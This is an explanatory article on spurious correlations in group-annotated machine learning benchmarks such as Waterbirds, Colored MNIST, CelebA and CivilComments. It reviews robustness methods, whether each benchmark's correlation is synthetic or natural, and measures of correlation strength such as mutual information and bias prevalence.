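# Synthetic and naturally occurring spurious correlations in group-annotated benchmarks

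## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the methods being ranked

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the correct answer that holds in most training examples but not in general. A classifier that relies on it can score well on average and still fail on the examples where the link doesn't hold. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. They compare these methods on a few public datasets, known as benchmarks, whose examples are labeled with both the misleading feature and the correct answer.

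Waterbirds is one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing cut-out photographs of birds on new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. A standard image network trained to tell the two types of bird apart reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would give 50%. The network had fitted all 4,795 training images perfectly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, but it relied heavily on water backgrounds to recognise waterbirds.

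Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy patterns first. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, showed this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits they tinted so that each digit nearly always had the same colour. A network trained to name the digit from these images scored 50.3% on a test set in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When they swapped the tasks, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit became the misleading cue, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. The correlation did harm only where the misleading feature was easier to learn than the intended one. In the harmful case, the loss on images that fitted the correlation fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. Several of the methods below exploit that delay.

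### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Each example has an input *x*, such as a photograph, and a label *y*. It also has an attribute *a*, a property other than the label that the benchmark treats as spurious, such as background, colour, gender or a mentioned identity. A group *g* contains all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so the two types of bird and two backgrounds in Waterbirds make four groups. A minority group is one that is rare in training because it breaks the correlation. In Waterbirds, the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

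Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, is ordinary training. It looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1% of the weight in the average. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average over examples with a maximum over groups:

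$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g*. The inner part picks out the group with the highest average loss, and the outer part searches for parameters that minimize this highest loss.

The maximum loss over the groups matters in practice because the model may later be used on data with the same groups in different and unknown proportions. Its average loss on any such mixture cannot exceed its loss on the worst group, so a low worst-group loss protects against any change in the proportions. It does not protect against changes within a group, such as a kind of lake that was in no training image.

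The corresponding evaluation metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of a model's accuracies over the groups. A toy example with 1,000 test images shows how much it can differ from average accuracy. Classifier A uses only the background, while Classifier B uses the bird but gets one in ten images wrong whatever the background.

| Group | Images | Correct, classifier A | Correct, classifier B |
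|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 720 | 720 (100%) | 648 (90%) |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 0 (0%) | 36 (90%) |
| Waterbird on water | 230 | 230 (100%) | 207 (90%) |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 (0%) | 9 (90%) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

A has higher average accuracy, but B has far higher worst-group accuracy. Real ERM models fall between the two. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) measured an ERM model's accuracy at 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The paper reports an average of 97.3% for this model because the convention on Waterbirds is to weight each group by its share of the training data. The plain mean of the four figures is 85.4%.

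Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses of its own. It depends on one group, often a small one. In the toy example, a single waterbird on land accounts for ten percentage points. The worst group is also not always the rarest. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to go with contradiction, the smallest group is pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation. Liu and colleagues found that ERM got 80.4% of that group right and did worst on neutral pairs with a negation, at 67.9%. A high score can also hide other faults. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on twelve datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest share of correct predictions for any predicted class. Lower precision could mean more false alarms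 from a medical classifier.

### Who has the group labels

Most datasets come with labels but without attributes, and adding the attributes is expensive. For a dataset of online comments, as Liu and colleagues point out, annotators have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. They also have to know beforehand which attribute might mislead a model. How much of this information a method receives therefore matters a great deal when comparing methods, and Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings:

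- group labels in both the training set and the validation set, the data that developers hold back to choose settings such as the length of training;
- group labels in the validation set only;
- no group labels in either.

Methods described as working "without group labels" often still use them in validation, though not in training. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing the validation labels too. Their own method, Just Train Twice, had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but only 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. Just Train Twice still scored 86.9% with a tenth of the labeled validation set (119 images), but dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth.

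Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about selecting models without group labels. They chose settings by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the labels, which requires no attributes. This lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two percentage points on average compared with using group labels in validation. The two results are compatible because average accuracy is a much poorer guide than worst-class accuracy. But some losses were larger than the average. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the models selected by worst-class accuracy were on average 5.0 points below the best available.

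The setting also changes what a method's name refers to. When training attributes are missing, Yang and colleagues run the group-based methods on classes instead. A "Group DRO" score in that setting is for a model that minimized its worst loss over two classes of bird, without access to the four groups. Anyone comparing rankings from different papers has to check which setting each used before interpreting a disagreement.

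### The methods

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains on the minimax objective above. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales its model updates by those weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that this was not enough for large networks, which can reduce every group's training loss to almost zero, so that even the highest group loss gives little training signal. They had to stop training early or add an unusually strong penalty on large parameters. On CelebA, the penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7% but did not improve ERM's.

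Group reweighting fixes the weights before training, usually at the inverse of each group's frequency. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Group resampling also balances the groups, but does so by drawing training examples from each group equally often. Both methods boost an easy group as much as an equally rare hard one, which Group DRO avoids by adjusting the weights during training. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that resampling overemphasized the rare group and performed slightly worse than ERM.

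Class reweighting and class resampling balance only the labels and need no attributes. They can still help minority groups, partly because rare groups often belong to rare classes. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so upweighting the whole class also upweights the few waterbirds on land. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) lists two class-balancing steps among the known remedies, discarding examples from large classes and sampling the classes evenly, each followed by plain ERM.

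LISA trains on blends of existing examples, some within one attribute value and some across different values, so that the attribute becomes less useful for prediction. It resembles Mixup, an older technique that blends random pairs of examples and their labels. In Yang and colleagues' results for the setting with no group labels, LISA and Mixup have identical scores on all twelve datasets. LISA without attributes is therefore probably the same method as Mixup, in which case a ranking that lists both counts one method twice.

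Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn a representation of the input for which the same linear classifier is the best one in every domain, where domains might be, for example, different data sources. This should exclude features whose relation to the label changes between domains. Yang and colleagues note that IRM requires group annotations during training, and their results for the setting with no group labels do not include it.

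Classifier retraining (CRT) and last-layer retraining both separate the layers that turn an input into features from the final layer that turns features into a label. CRT trains the whole network, then freezes the features and retrains the classifier on class-balanced samples. It comes from research on rare classes and doesn't require attribute annotations.

Last-layer retraining, usually called deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts from an ordinary ERM model and refits only the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) sets out the premise that ERM already learns features of the bird as well as the background, and only weights them badly. Refitting one linear layer also takes very little compute. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*,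 Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) dispute that retraining the last layer is enough. They applied DFR to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF) use a first model's mistakes in place of group labels during training. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *Correct-N-Contrast*. They found that when the correlation is strong, an ERM model's internal representations depend heavily on the spurious attribute, even though the model is trained only on class labels. Its errors therefore tend to fall on examples where the attribute and label disagree.

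JTT trains an ERM model for a limited time and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model with each of those examples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the collected errors, against 1.2% of the training set. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented among the errors, even though they fit the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are rare overall, and when they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by six points. Some of JTT's benefit therefore seems to come from balancing the classes.

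LfF trains its two networks side by side. The first uses a loss function that favours examples it already predicts with confidence, which pushes it further towards the easy pattern. The second weights each example by the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. Early in training, a waterbird on water gets a small weight because the first network's loss on it is small, while a waterbird on land gets a weight close to one.

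### Two questions about the benchmarks

Which methods appear to work often depends on the benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the method that ranked first on Waterbirds came second from last on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings.

The source of a benchmark's spurious correlation might matter here. The builders of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST introduced the correlation and chose its strength. In CelebA, where blond hair correlates with gender, and in CivilComments, where toxic language correlates with mentions of certain identities, the correlation was already in the data. A builder who sets the correlation can vary it while holding the rest of the dataset fixed, which should make the measurement cleaner. But this control may reduce external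 validity, the extent to which a benchmark result holds on the data the benchmark stands for. Does controlling the correlation really make measurement cleaner at the expense of external validity? And do methods that rank highly on benchmarks with synthetic correlations also rank highly on those with naturally occurring ones?

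## What makes a correlation synthetic or natural

A correlation is synthetic if the benchmark's builder set how often it holds in the training data, and natural if the collected data already contained it. But this single test does not separate the several decisions involved in making Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

### Two datasets with a correlation the builder set

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into Colored MNIST to try out their method, IRM. They divided the images into two training environments and one test environment, each with its own rule for colours, and processed every image in four steps:

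1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

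The benchmark depends on the label flips in step 2, because they make a classifier that reads every digit perfectly right only 75% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the colour is right 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second. When digit and colour point to different labels, the colour is more likely to be right in both environments. A method that only minimizes training error should therefore rely on the colour, which is right just 10% of the time in the test environment.

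The results were close to this. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. In the test environment, IRM reached 66.9%, and a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0%.

This design uses very little of the original images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaces each image with two bits, one for which half of the digits it belongs to and one for its colour, and describes each environment by two flip rates. The training environments become (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), which completely specify the correlation. The other three datasets have no such short description.

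The name "Colored MNIST" now covers several datasets. Versions with two labels and two colours have four groups, so researchers can also score methods by worst-group accuracy, as Bell and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues use five classes of digit and five colours. They vary the share of training images that get their class's colour from 20% to 95% or more, and they colour the test images at random. With five colours, a share of 20% means there is no correlation. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) has a version that labels digits as even or odd and colours either the digit or the background.

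Scores on these versions are hard to compare because a classifier that used only colour would get 10% in the original test environment but about 20% in the version with five randomly assigned colours.

Waterbirds uses photographs instead of tinted digits. Sagawa and colleagues started from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of bird photographs, each annotated with the bird's species and a mask marking its pixels. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They used the masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene photograph from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests.

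Only the training set has the 95% match between birds and backgrounds. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between land and water. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds there, so the four groups differ in size, but the background no longer gives information about the bird. Without this step, the rare groups would have contained too few images to estimate accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues note that they could do this only for Waterbirds, because they could not generate more examples of the rare groups in their other datasets.

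The even split also makes the benchmark easier than practice in one respect. A practitioner would normally hold out a random part of the training data for validation, and this part would be as skewed as the rest. Choosing a method's settings by worst-group accuracy would then rely on a handful of images. Sagawa and colleagues point this out, and say they preferred stable settings to compare methods more fairly.

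### Two datasets with a correlation already in the data

The portraits in CelebA come with yes-or-no annotations such as *Smiling*, *Eyeglasses* and *Wearing Lipstick*. Sagawa and colleagues turned the dataset into a spurious correlation benchmark without changing any images. They used *Blond Hair* as the label and *Male* as the spurious attribute, and kept the official training, validation and test sets. Bell and colleagues specify that *Male* is binary gender as an annotator perceived it, so it doesn't record how the people in the photographs identify.

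Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (less than 1%) show blond men, while the largest group has 71,629. These group sizes follow from who is in the portraits and how annotators described them, rather than from a deliberate choice.

In an additional experiment on the same dataset, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the *Male* annotation with *Wearing Lipstick* and added four attributes as distractors: *Eyeglasses*, *Smiling*, *Double Chin* and *Oval Face*. Group DRO, trained on the resulting 64 groups, reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the *Male* annotation and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick could stand in for gender because the two are correlated in the portraits. A photograph of a woman may contain many such cues, and the cue a network learns to use may differ from the annotation that defines the groups.

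CivilComments consists of comments that readers posted on news sites. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that they came from independent English-language sites between 2015 and 2017. The platform that hosted them, Civil Comments, closed in 2017. The company then made the comments public for research, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

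*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowd workers rated about 1.8 million comments for toxicity, defined as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, the workers also answered questions such as which genders or which races and ethnicities the comment referred to. Their answers picked up references that a keyword search would miss, such as one to people who don't believe in any god.

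The annotations revealed large differences in toxicity:

| Comments | Share rated toxic |
|---|---|
| All comments | 8.0% |
| Mentioning women | 13.7% |
| Mentioning men | 15.0% |
| Mentioning transgender people | 21.3% |
| Mentioning heterosexual people | 22.8% |
| Mentioning homosexual people | 28.4% |

A model trained on such data can learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments that mention it.

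The sampling affected these frequencies somewhat. Borkan and colleagues preselected some of the 450,000 comments with models trained on earlier identity annotations, so that crowd workers would often see identity content. This raised the share of comments that mention an identity. It probably had less effect on how toxic those comments were, since the models detected identities rather than toxicity. But if the models detected some kinds of mention more easily than others, the preselection could have shifted the toxicity rates too.

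Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made further decisions to turn the dataset into a worst-group benchmark for *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data. They counted a comment as toxic if a majority of its raters did, and used the same rule for identities. They kept eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. To get groups large enough to measure, they merged five of the original categories into "LGBTQ" and another five into "other religions". They left out psychiatric or mental illness because it had too little data.

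Combining each identity with each label gives 16 groups. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, these overlap. A comment that mentions both Muslims and women belongs to two of them, and one that mentions no identity belongs to none.

Koh and colleagues split CivilComments by randomly assigning whole articles to the training, validation and test sets, so all the comments on an article stay together. The groups have similar proportions in all three sets. Since they couldn't write new toxic comments about rare identities, they moved articles from the original training data to the test set until it had three times as many articles. Even so, the smallest test group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has only 520 comments. Other studies use versions of CivilComments with different groups and sizes.

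### Four choices

The word "synthetic" combines four choices, and a different person can make each of them:

- **Frequency:** who set how often the label and the attribute go together in training?
- **Rendering:** who put the attribute into the input, as pixels or as words?
- **Task:** who picked the label to predict and the attribute to treat as spurious?
- **Test mix:** who set the proportions of the groups in the test data?

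| Dataset | Frequency | Rendering | Task | Test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Builder: colour contradicts the label in 10% or 20% of images | Builder: tints the image | Builder: invents a two-way label and adds colour | Builder: colour contradicts the label in 90% of images |
| Waterbirds | Builder: 95% of each type of bird on the matching background | Builder: pastes the bird onto a photographed scene | Builder: sorts species into two types and adds backgrounds | Builder: each type split evenly between land and water |
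| CelebA | Already in the portraits | Already in the portraits | Researchers: choose two of the existing annotations | Official split, left as it was |
| CivilComments | Mostly already in the comments, with some preselection for identity content | Written by the commenters | Researchers: choose what to ask raters and which identities to keep or merge | Random split by article, with proportions similar to training |

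Researchers chose the task in all four datasets. CelebA's photographs and frequencies are naturally occurring, but researchers chose to predict blond hair and treat gender as a distraction. The seven annotations named above already allow 42 combinations of a label and a spurious attribute, some of which would be strongly correlated and others hardly at all.

Sagawa and colleagues chose their label and attribute to study how models link labels to demographic information, but a weakly correlated pair would not have made a useful test. Researchers who need ERM to fail will look for a correlation strong enough to cause that, so by choosing which correlation to use, they have some influence over the strength of a natural correlation too.

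Whether an attribute is rendered into the image affects which other features correlate with it. Colored MNIST assigns colour at random given the label, so colour has no connection to the digit's thickness or slant beyond what the label explains. In CelebA's portraits, gender correlates with lipstick and probably also with hair length, clothing and other make-up, so when a method fails, it is harder to tell which of these features the model used.

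The mix of groups in the test set matters less for worst-group accuracy than for other scores, because accuracy within a group doesn't depend on the group's size. The original Colored MNIST, however, is scored by ordinary accuracy over the whole test environment. A model that predicts from colour alone gets 10% there only because Arjovsky and colleagues set the colour flip rate to 0.9 in that environment. At a rate of 0.5, it would get 50%.

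Because a benchmark can be synthetic in some of the four choices and natural in others, researchers do not use the labels consistently. Arjovsky and colleagues call Colored MNIST a synthetic task, and few would object. But Yang and colleagues include Waterbirds among their twelve "real-world datasets", which fits the photographs but not the way the birds and backgrounds were combined. The definition at the start of this section depends only on frequency, so Waterbirds counts as synthetic.

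### Borderline cases

Even with a definition, Waterbirds doesn't fit neatly into the synthetic category. All of its birds and scenes come from real photographs, and many of the original CUB pictures of gulls and pelicans presumably showed them near water. When Sagawa and colleagues cut out the birds, they removed whatever natural correlation there was, then added a new one in the same direction. The 95% figure is therefore artificial, although waterbirds do tend to appear near water in nature.

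Bell and colleagues made a variant, Citybirds, without that resemblance to nature. They ran the Waterbirds scripts with urban backgrounds (streets and downtown areas) and rural ones (farms and cultivated fields). The group sizes and the answers to all four questions above are the same as for Waterbirds, but there is no obvious reason why waterbirds and landbirds should differ in how often they appear in cities.

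Bell and colleagues compared the two datasets using K, their score for how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task for a given model. Both datasets scored 1.32, so an arbitrary pairing caused about as much difficulty as a plausible one for the image network they tested. A single comparison, with a dataset they designed to be a clone of Waterbirds, isn't enough to settle whether realism matters. But it suggests that a correlation doesn't need to make sense to a person to mislead a network.

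Bell and colleagues built another dataset, Animals vs. Plants, from ordinary photographs from Asia and Europe. They matched the group sizes of Waterbirds, so the type of organism correlates with the continent exactly as strongly as the type of bird correlates with the background in Waterbirds. The correlation is synthetic, even though the photographs are unaltered, because Bell and colleagues set how often each type of organism appears with each continent.

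K was only 0.22 this time. A simple classifier that used a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent better than chance, so a model had little to exploit. Setting the frequency of a correlation therefore creates a problem only if the attribute is also visible to the model, which a builder can ensure by rendering it.

MetaShift is harder to classify as synthetic or natural. Its title describes it as "a dataset of datasets", and researchers assemble a task from it by choosing subsets of existing photographs. In the task that Yang and colleagues and Bell and colleagues use, the label is cat or dog and the attribute is an indoor or outdoor scene. The photographs show the animals where they really were, but whoever chooses the subsets also affects how often cats appear indoors.

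The resulting imbalance is fairly mild. In Yang and colleagues' version, the smallest of the four groups makes up 8.6% of the 2,276 training images, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds. K is also low, at 0.18. If MetaShift and Waterbirds rank methods differently, this difference in severity could explain it, regardless of how the two correlations arose.

The naturally occurring correlation in CelebA can be made synthetic. Bell and colleagues varied the correlation between hair colour and gender by leaving out some images, while keeping the total number of images constant across versions. They did not alter any images, labels or attributes, but the correlation in these versions is synthetic because they decided how strong it would be.

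Subsampling is limited by the number of images already in each group. A builder who pastes images together can always put another waterbird in a forest, but CelebA's training set has only 1,387 blond men. A subsampled version with four groups of equal size could therefore have at most 5,548 training images, about 3% of the original.

Researchers have also resampled CivilComments. According to Koh and colleagues, Adragna and colleagues built a simplified variant with artificial training and test environments and used it to show that IRM can help minority groups. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' own identities affect their judgments, took 8,500 comments for each of two identity groups and 8,500 that mention neither. This fixed how often each identity appears without controlling its correlation with the toxicity label.

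Some correlations that no one set deliberately might still not exist outside the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI to artifacts of crowdsourcing, meaning the way paid workers wrote the sentences. The correlation is natural in that it existed before anyone used MultiNLI to study spurious correlations, but it may reflect those workers' habits more than how people contradict each other elsewhere.

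The same doubt applies to CivilComments. Borkan and colleagues list several possible sources of bias in toxicity models, including the makeup of the site's users, the prejudices of the raters and the selection of comments for rating. Only the first concerns what people post. Calling a correlation natural therefore means only that the benchmark's builder did not set it, and the correlation may not represent the world.

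Synthetic and natural benchmarks thus differ by degree and on several axes at once, which complicates any comparison between them. Colored MNIST and CelebA differ in who set the frequency, who rendered the attribute and who set the test mix, but also in subject matter and in how hard the intended task is. If a method does well on one and badly on the other, the origin of the correlation is only one possible explanation. Comparing CelebA with a subsampled CelebA comes much closer to isolating the effect of origin, since the images, the label and the attribute stay the same.

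## How strong a spurious correlation is

If methods rank differently on Waterbirds and CelebA, the reason might be that one correlation is stronger than the other, not that one is synthetic and the other natural. Which correlation is stronger depends on the measure. By most measures that use only the training counts, the correlation is much stronger in Waterbirds, but K, which compares trained models, is higher for CelebA.

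### The training counts

Most measures need only the number of training images in each group. Yang and colleagues list the largest and smallest groups in each dataset. For Waterbirds, these are the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of landbirds on land, so there must be about 3,682 landbirds in total, 184 of them on water. The remaining 1,057 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water.

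| Waterbirds | Land | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

CelebA's annotations divide its images into 71,629 of women without blond hair, 66,874 of men without blond hair, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men.

| CelebA | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
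| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

### Two conditional probabilities

The 95% that papers quote for Waterbirds is P(*a* | *y*), the probability of an attribute value given the label. In the dataset, 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on water and 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds are on land, or 95.0% in each case.

The reverse probability, P(*y* | *a*), is 98.4% for a landbird given a land background (3,498 of 3,554 images) but only 85.2% for a waterbird given a water background (1,057 of 1,241). The second figure is lower because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so the 5% of landbirds on water add up to 184 images.

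In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a measure of strength should condition on the spurious attribute. That attribute is usually easier to learn, so a model can use it early in training to predict the label. On this view, "95%" describes how Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset better than it describes how much the background can help a classifier predict the label.

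The choice matters less for the original Colored MNIST. Its two labels are about equally common, and so are its two colours, so the colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of training images whichever of the two is given. In CelebA it matters a great deal:

| Dataset | Given the label | Given the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95.0% of landbirds are on land | 98.4% of land images show a landbird |
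| | 95.0% of waterbirds are on water | 85.2% of water images show a waterbird |
| CelebA | 94.3% of blond people are women | 24.2% of women are blond |
| | 48.3% of non-blond people are men | 98.0% of men are not blond |

The 94.3% or the 98.0% alone makes CelebA's correlation look about as strong as the one in Waterbirds, while the other two figures make it look weak or absent.

Both probabilities also fail to account for how common each label is, as Kuang and colleagues point out. In CelebA, 98.0% of men are not blond, but neither are 85.1% of all the people in the dataset. If 98% of everyone were not blond, the same would be true of 98% of men even if gender and hair color were uncorrelated.

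On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that sees only the background can identify the bird correctly 95.0% of the time, against 76.8% for always answering "landbird". On CelebA, women are more likely than men to have blond hair (24.2% against 2.0%), but "not blond" is still the best guess for both. A classifier that sees only gender can therefore do no better than always answering "not blond", which is right 85.1% of the time.

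### Mutual information

Mutual information takes the frequencies of labels and attributes into account. It compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if label and attribute were independent:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a}\sum_{y} P(a,y)\,\ln\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)\,P(y)}$$

It is zero if the two are independent. To compare datasets, Yang and colleagues divide it by the average entropy of the label and the attribute:

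$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(Y)+H(A)}, \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

Entropy, *H*, measures how uncertain a variable is and is highest when all its values are equally common. The normalized score reaches 1 when the label and attribute determine each other completely. The base of the logarithm cancels out in this score, and the calculations below use natural logarithms.

In Waterbirds, 22.0% of training images show a waterbird on water. If birds and backgrounds were independent, the figure would be 6.0% (23.2% waterbirds times 25.9% water backgrounds). This group contributes 0.220 × ln(0.220/0.060), or about 0.287, to the mutual information between label and background. Landbirds on land add 0.181, and the two minority groups subtract 0.063 and 0.031, for a total of about 0.373. The entropies are 0.542 for the label and 0.572 for the background, so the normalized score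 is 2 × 0.373 / 1.114, or 0.67.

The same calculation for CelebA gives a mutual information of 0.058 and entropies of 0.421 and 0.680, so the normalized score is 0.11. The two training environments of the original Colored MNIST score about 0.28 and 0.53. By this measure, both synthetic benchmarks have much stronger correlations than CelebA.

But CelebA could not have scored much higher than 0.11. It contains nearly four times as many women as blond people, so even if every blond person were a woman, only 25.7% of the women would be blond, and the normalized score would be 0.16. The low score therefore reflects this imbalance as well as the number of blond men.

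Kuang and colleagues also discuss an older measure from Nam and colleagues, the entropy of the label given the attribute. It is 0.17 for Waterbirds and 0.36 for CelebA, and it would be 0 if the attribute fully determined the label. These values should be compared with the entropy of the label alone. CelebA would score 0.42 even if hair colour and gender were unrelated, because blond hair is rare.

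### Magnitude and prevalence

Mutual information gives one number for the whole attribute, which can hide large differences between its values. In CelebA, "male" nearly rules out blond hair, while "female" says little about it. Kuang and colleagues therefore score each attribute value separately. Their bias magnitude is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the labels overall and the labels among examples with that value:

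$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

They prefer a divergence to a difference in entropy because entropy can stay the same even when the distribution of labels changes greatly. Suppose 90% of all images show landbirds, but 90% of those with a water background show waterbirds. The labels are as predictable among images with a water background as among all images, so the entropy is the same, but the bias magnitude of the water background is 1.76.

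For "male" in CelebA, the magnitude is 0.149 × ln(0.149/0.020) + 0.851 × ln(0.851/0.980), which comes to about 0.18. The other values follow in the same way:

| Attribute value | Share of training images | Change in the rarer label | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25.9% | Waterbirds: 23.2% overall, 85.2% on water | 0.96 |
| Land | 74.1% | Waterbirds: 23.2% overall, 1.6% on land | 0.43 |
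| Male | 41.9% | Blond: 14.9% overall, 2.0% of men | 0.18 |
| Female | 58.1% | Blond: 14.9% overall, 24.2% of women | 0.03 |

Bias prevalence then turns these scores into one number for the dataset. It is the share of training examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above a threshold θ:

$$\text{Prv}(\theta) = \sum_{a\,:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

At a threshold of 0.1, both backgrounds in Waterbirds count as informative, so its prevalence is 1. In CelebA, only "male" counts, so its prevalence is 0.42. Kuang and colleagues call the remaining examples bias-neutral. The usual division of a training set into examples that fit the correlation and examples that break it does not account for them.

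The threshold has a large effect on prevalence. CelebA's prevalence is 1 below a threshold of about 0.03, 0.42 from there to 0.18, and 0 above that. Waterbirds' prevalence is 1 up to a threshold of 0.43 and then drops to 0.26.

The order of the two distributions also matters, because KL divergence isn't symmetric. The opposite order has a natural interpretation, since averaging its scores over the attribute values gives the mutual information. In that order, "male" scores 0.098, just under the threshold, so CelebA's prevalence would be 0 instead of 0.42.

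Another problem with Kuang and colleagues' order is that the magnitude is infinite for any attribute value that never occurs with one of the labels. This would affect NICO++, where the smallest group has no training images, according to Yang and colleagues.

### COCO, COMPAS and the real world

Kuang and colleagues used these measures to argue that benchmarks exaggerate real correlations. They looked at COCO, a large collection of internet images in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and COMPAS, a dataset in which the risk scores a commercial algorithm gave to convicted criminals correlate with race. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, compared with 1 for the existing benchmarks they analysed.

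In COCO, the informative value, presumably the presence of a skateboard, is rare but has a fairly high magnitude. In COMPAS, prevalence and magnitude are both low. Prevalence matters for methods because Kuang and colleagues found that several methods that do well on the usual benchmarks fall behind ERM when it is low.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence outside benchmarks. They consider a label and an attribute with two values each, where each attribute value goes with one label. For this analysis they replace KL divergence with a simpler score φ. It is the rise in the probability of the associated label once the attribute value is known, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

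$$\phi_a = \frac{P(y_a \mid a) - P(y_a)}{1 - P(y_a)}$$

Here *y_a* is the label that goes with the value *a*. A score of 0 means the value adds no information, and 1 means it guarantees the label. Prevalence is high if φ exceeds the threshold for both values.

Their first proposition is that high prevalence requires the attribute to be about as common as the label it goes with. If *p_t* is the share of examples with the label and *p_s* the share with the attribute value, then

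$$\theta\,p_t \;\le\; p_s \;\le\; \frac{p_t}{p_t + \theta\,(1-p_t)}$$

As θ approaches 1, both bounds approach *p_t*, so the two shares must be equal. At lower thresholds, they can differ considerably. For example, with a label share of 15% and a threshold of 0.5, the attribute share can be anywhere from 7.5% to 26%.

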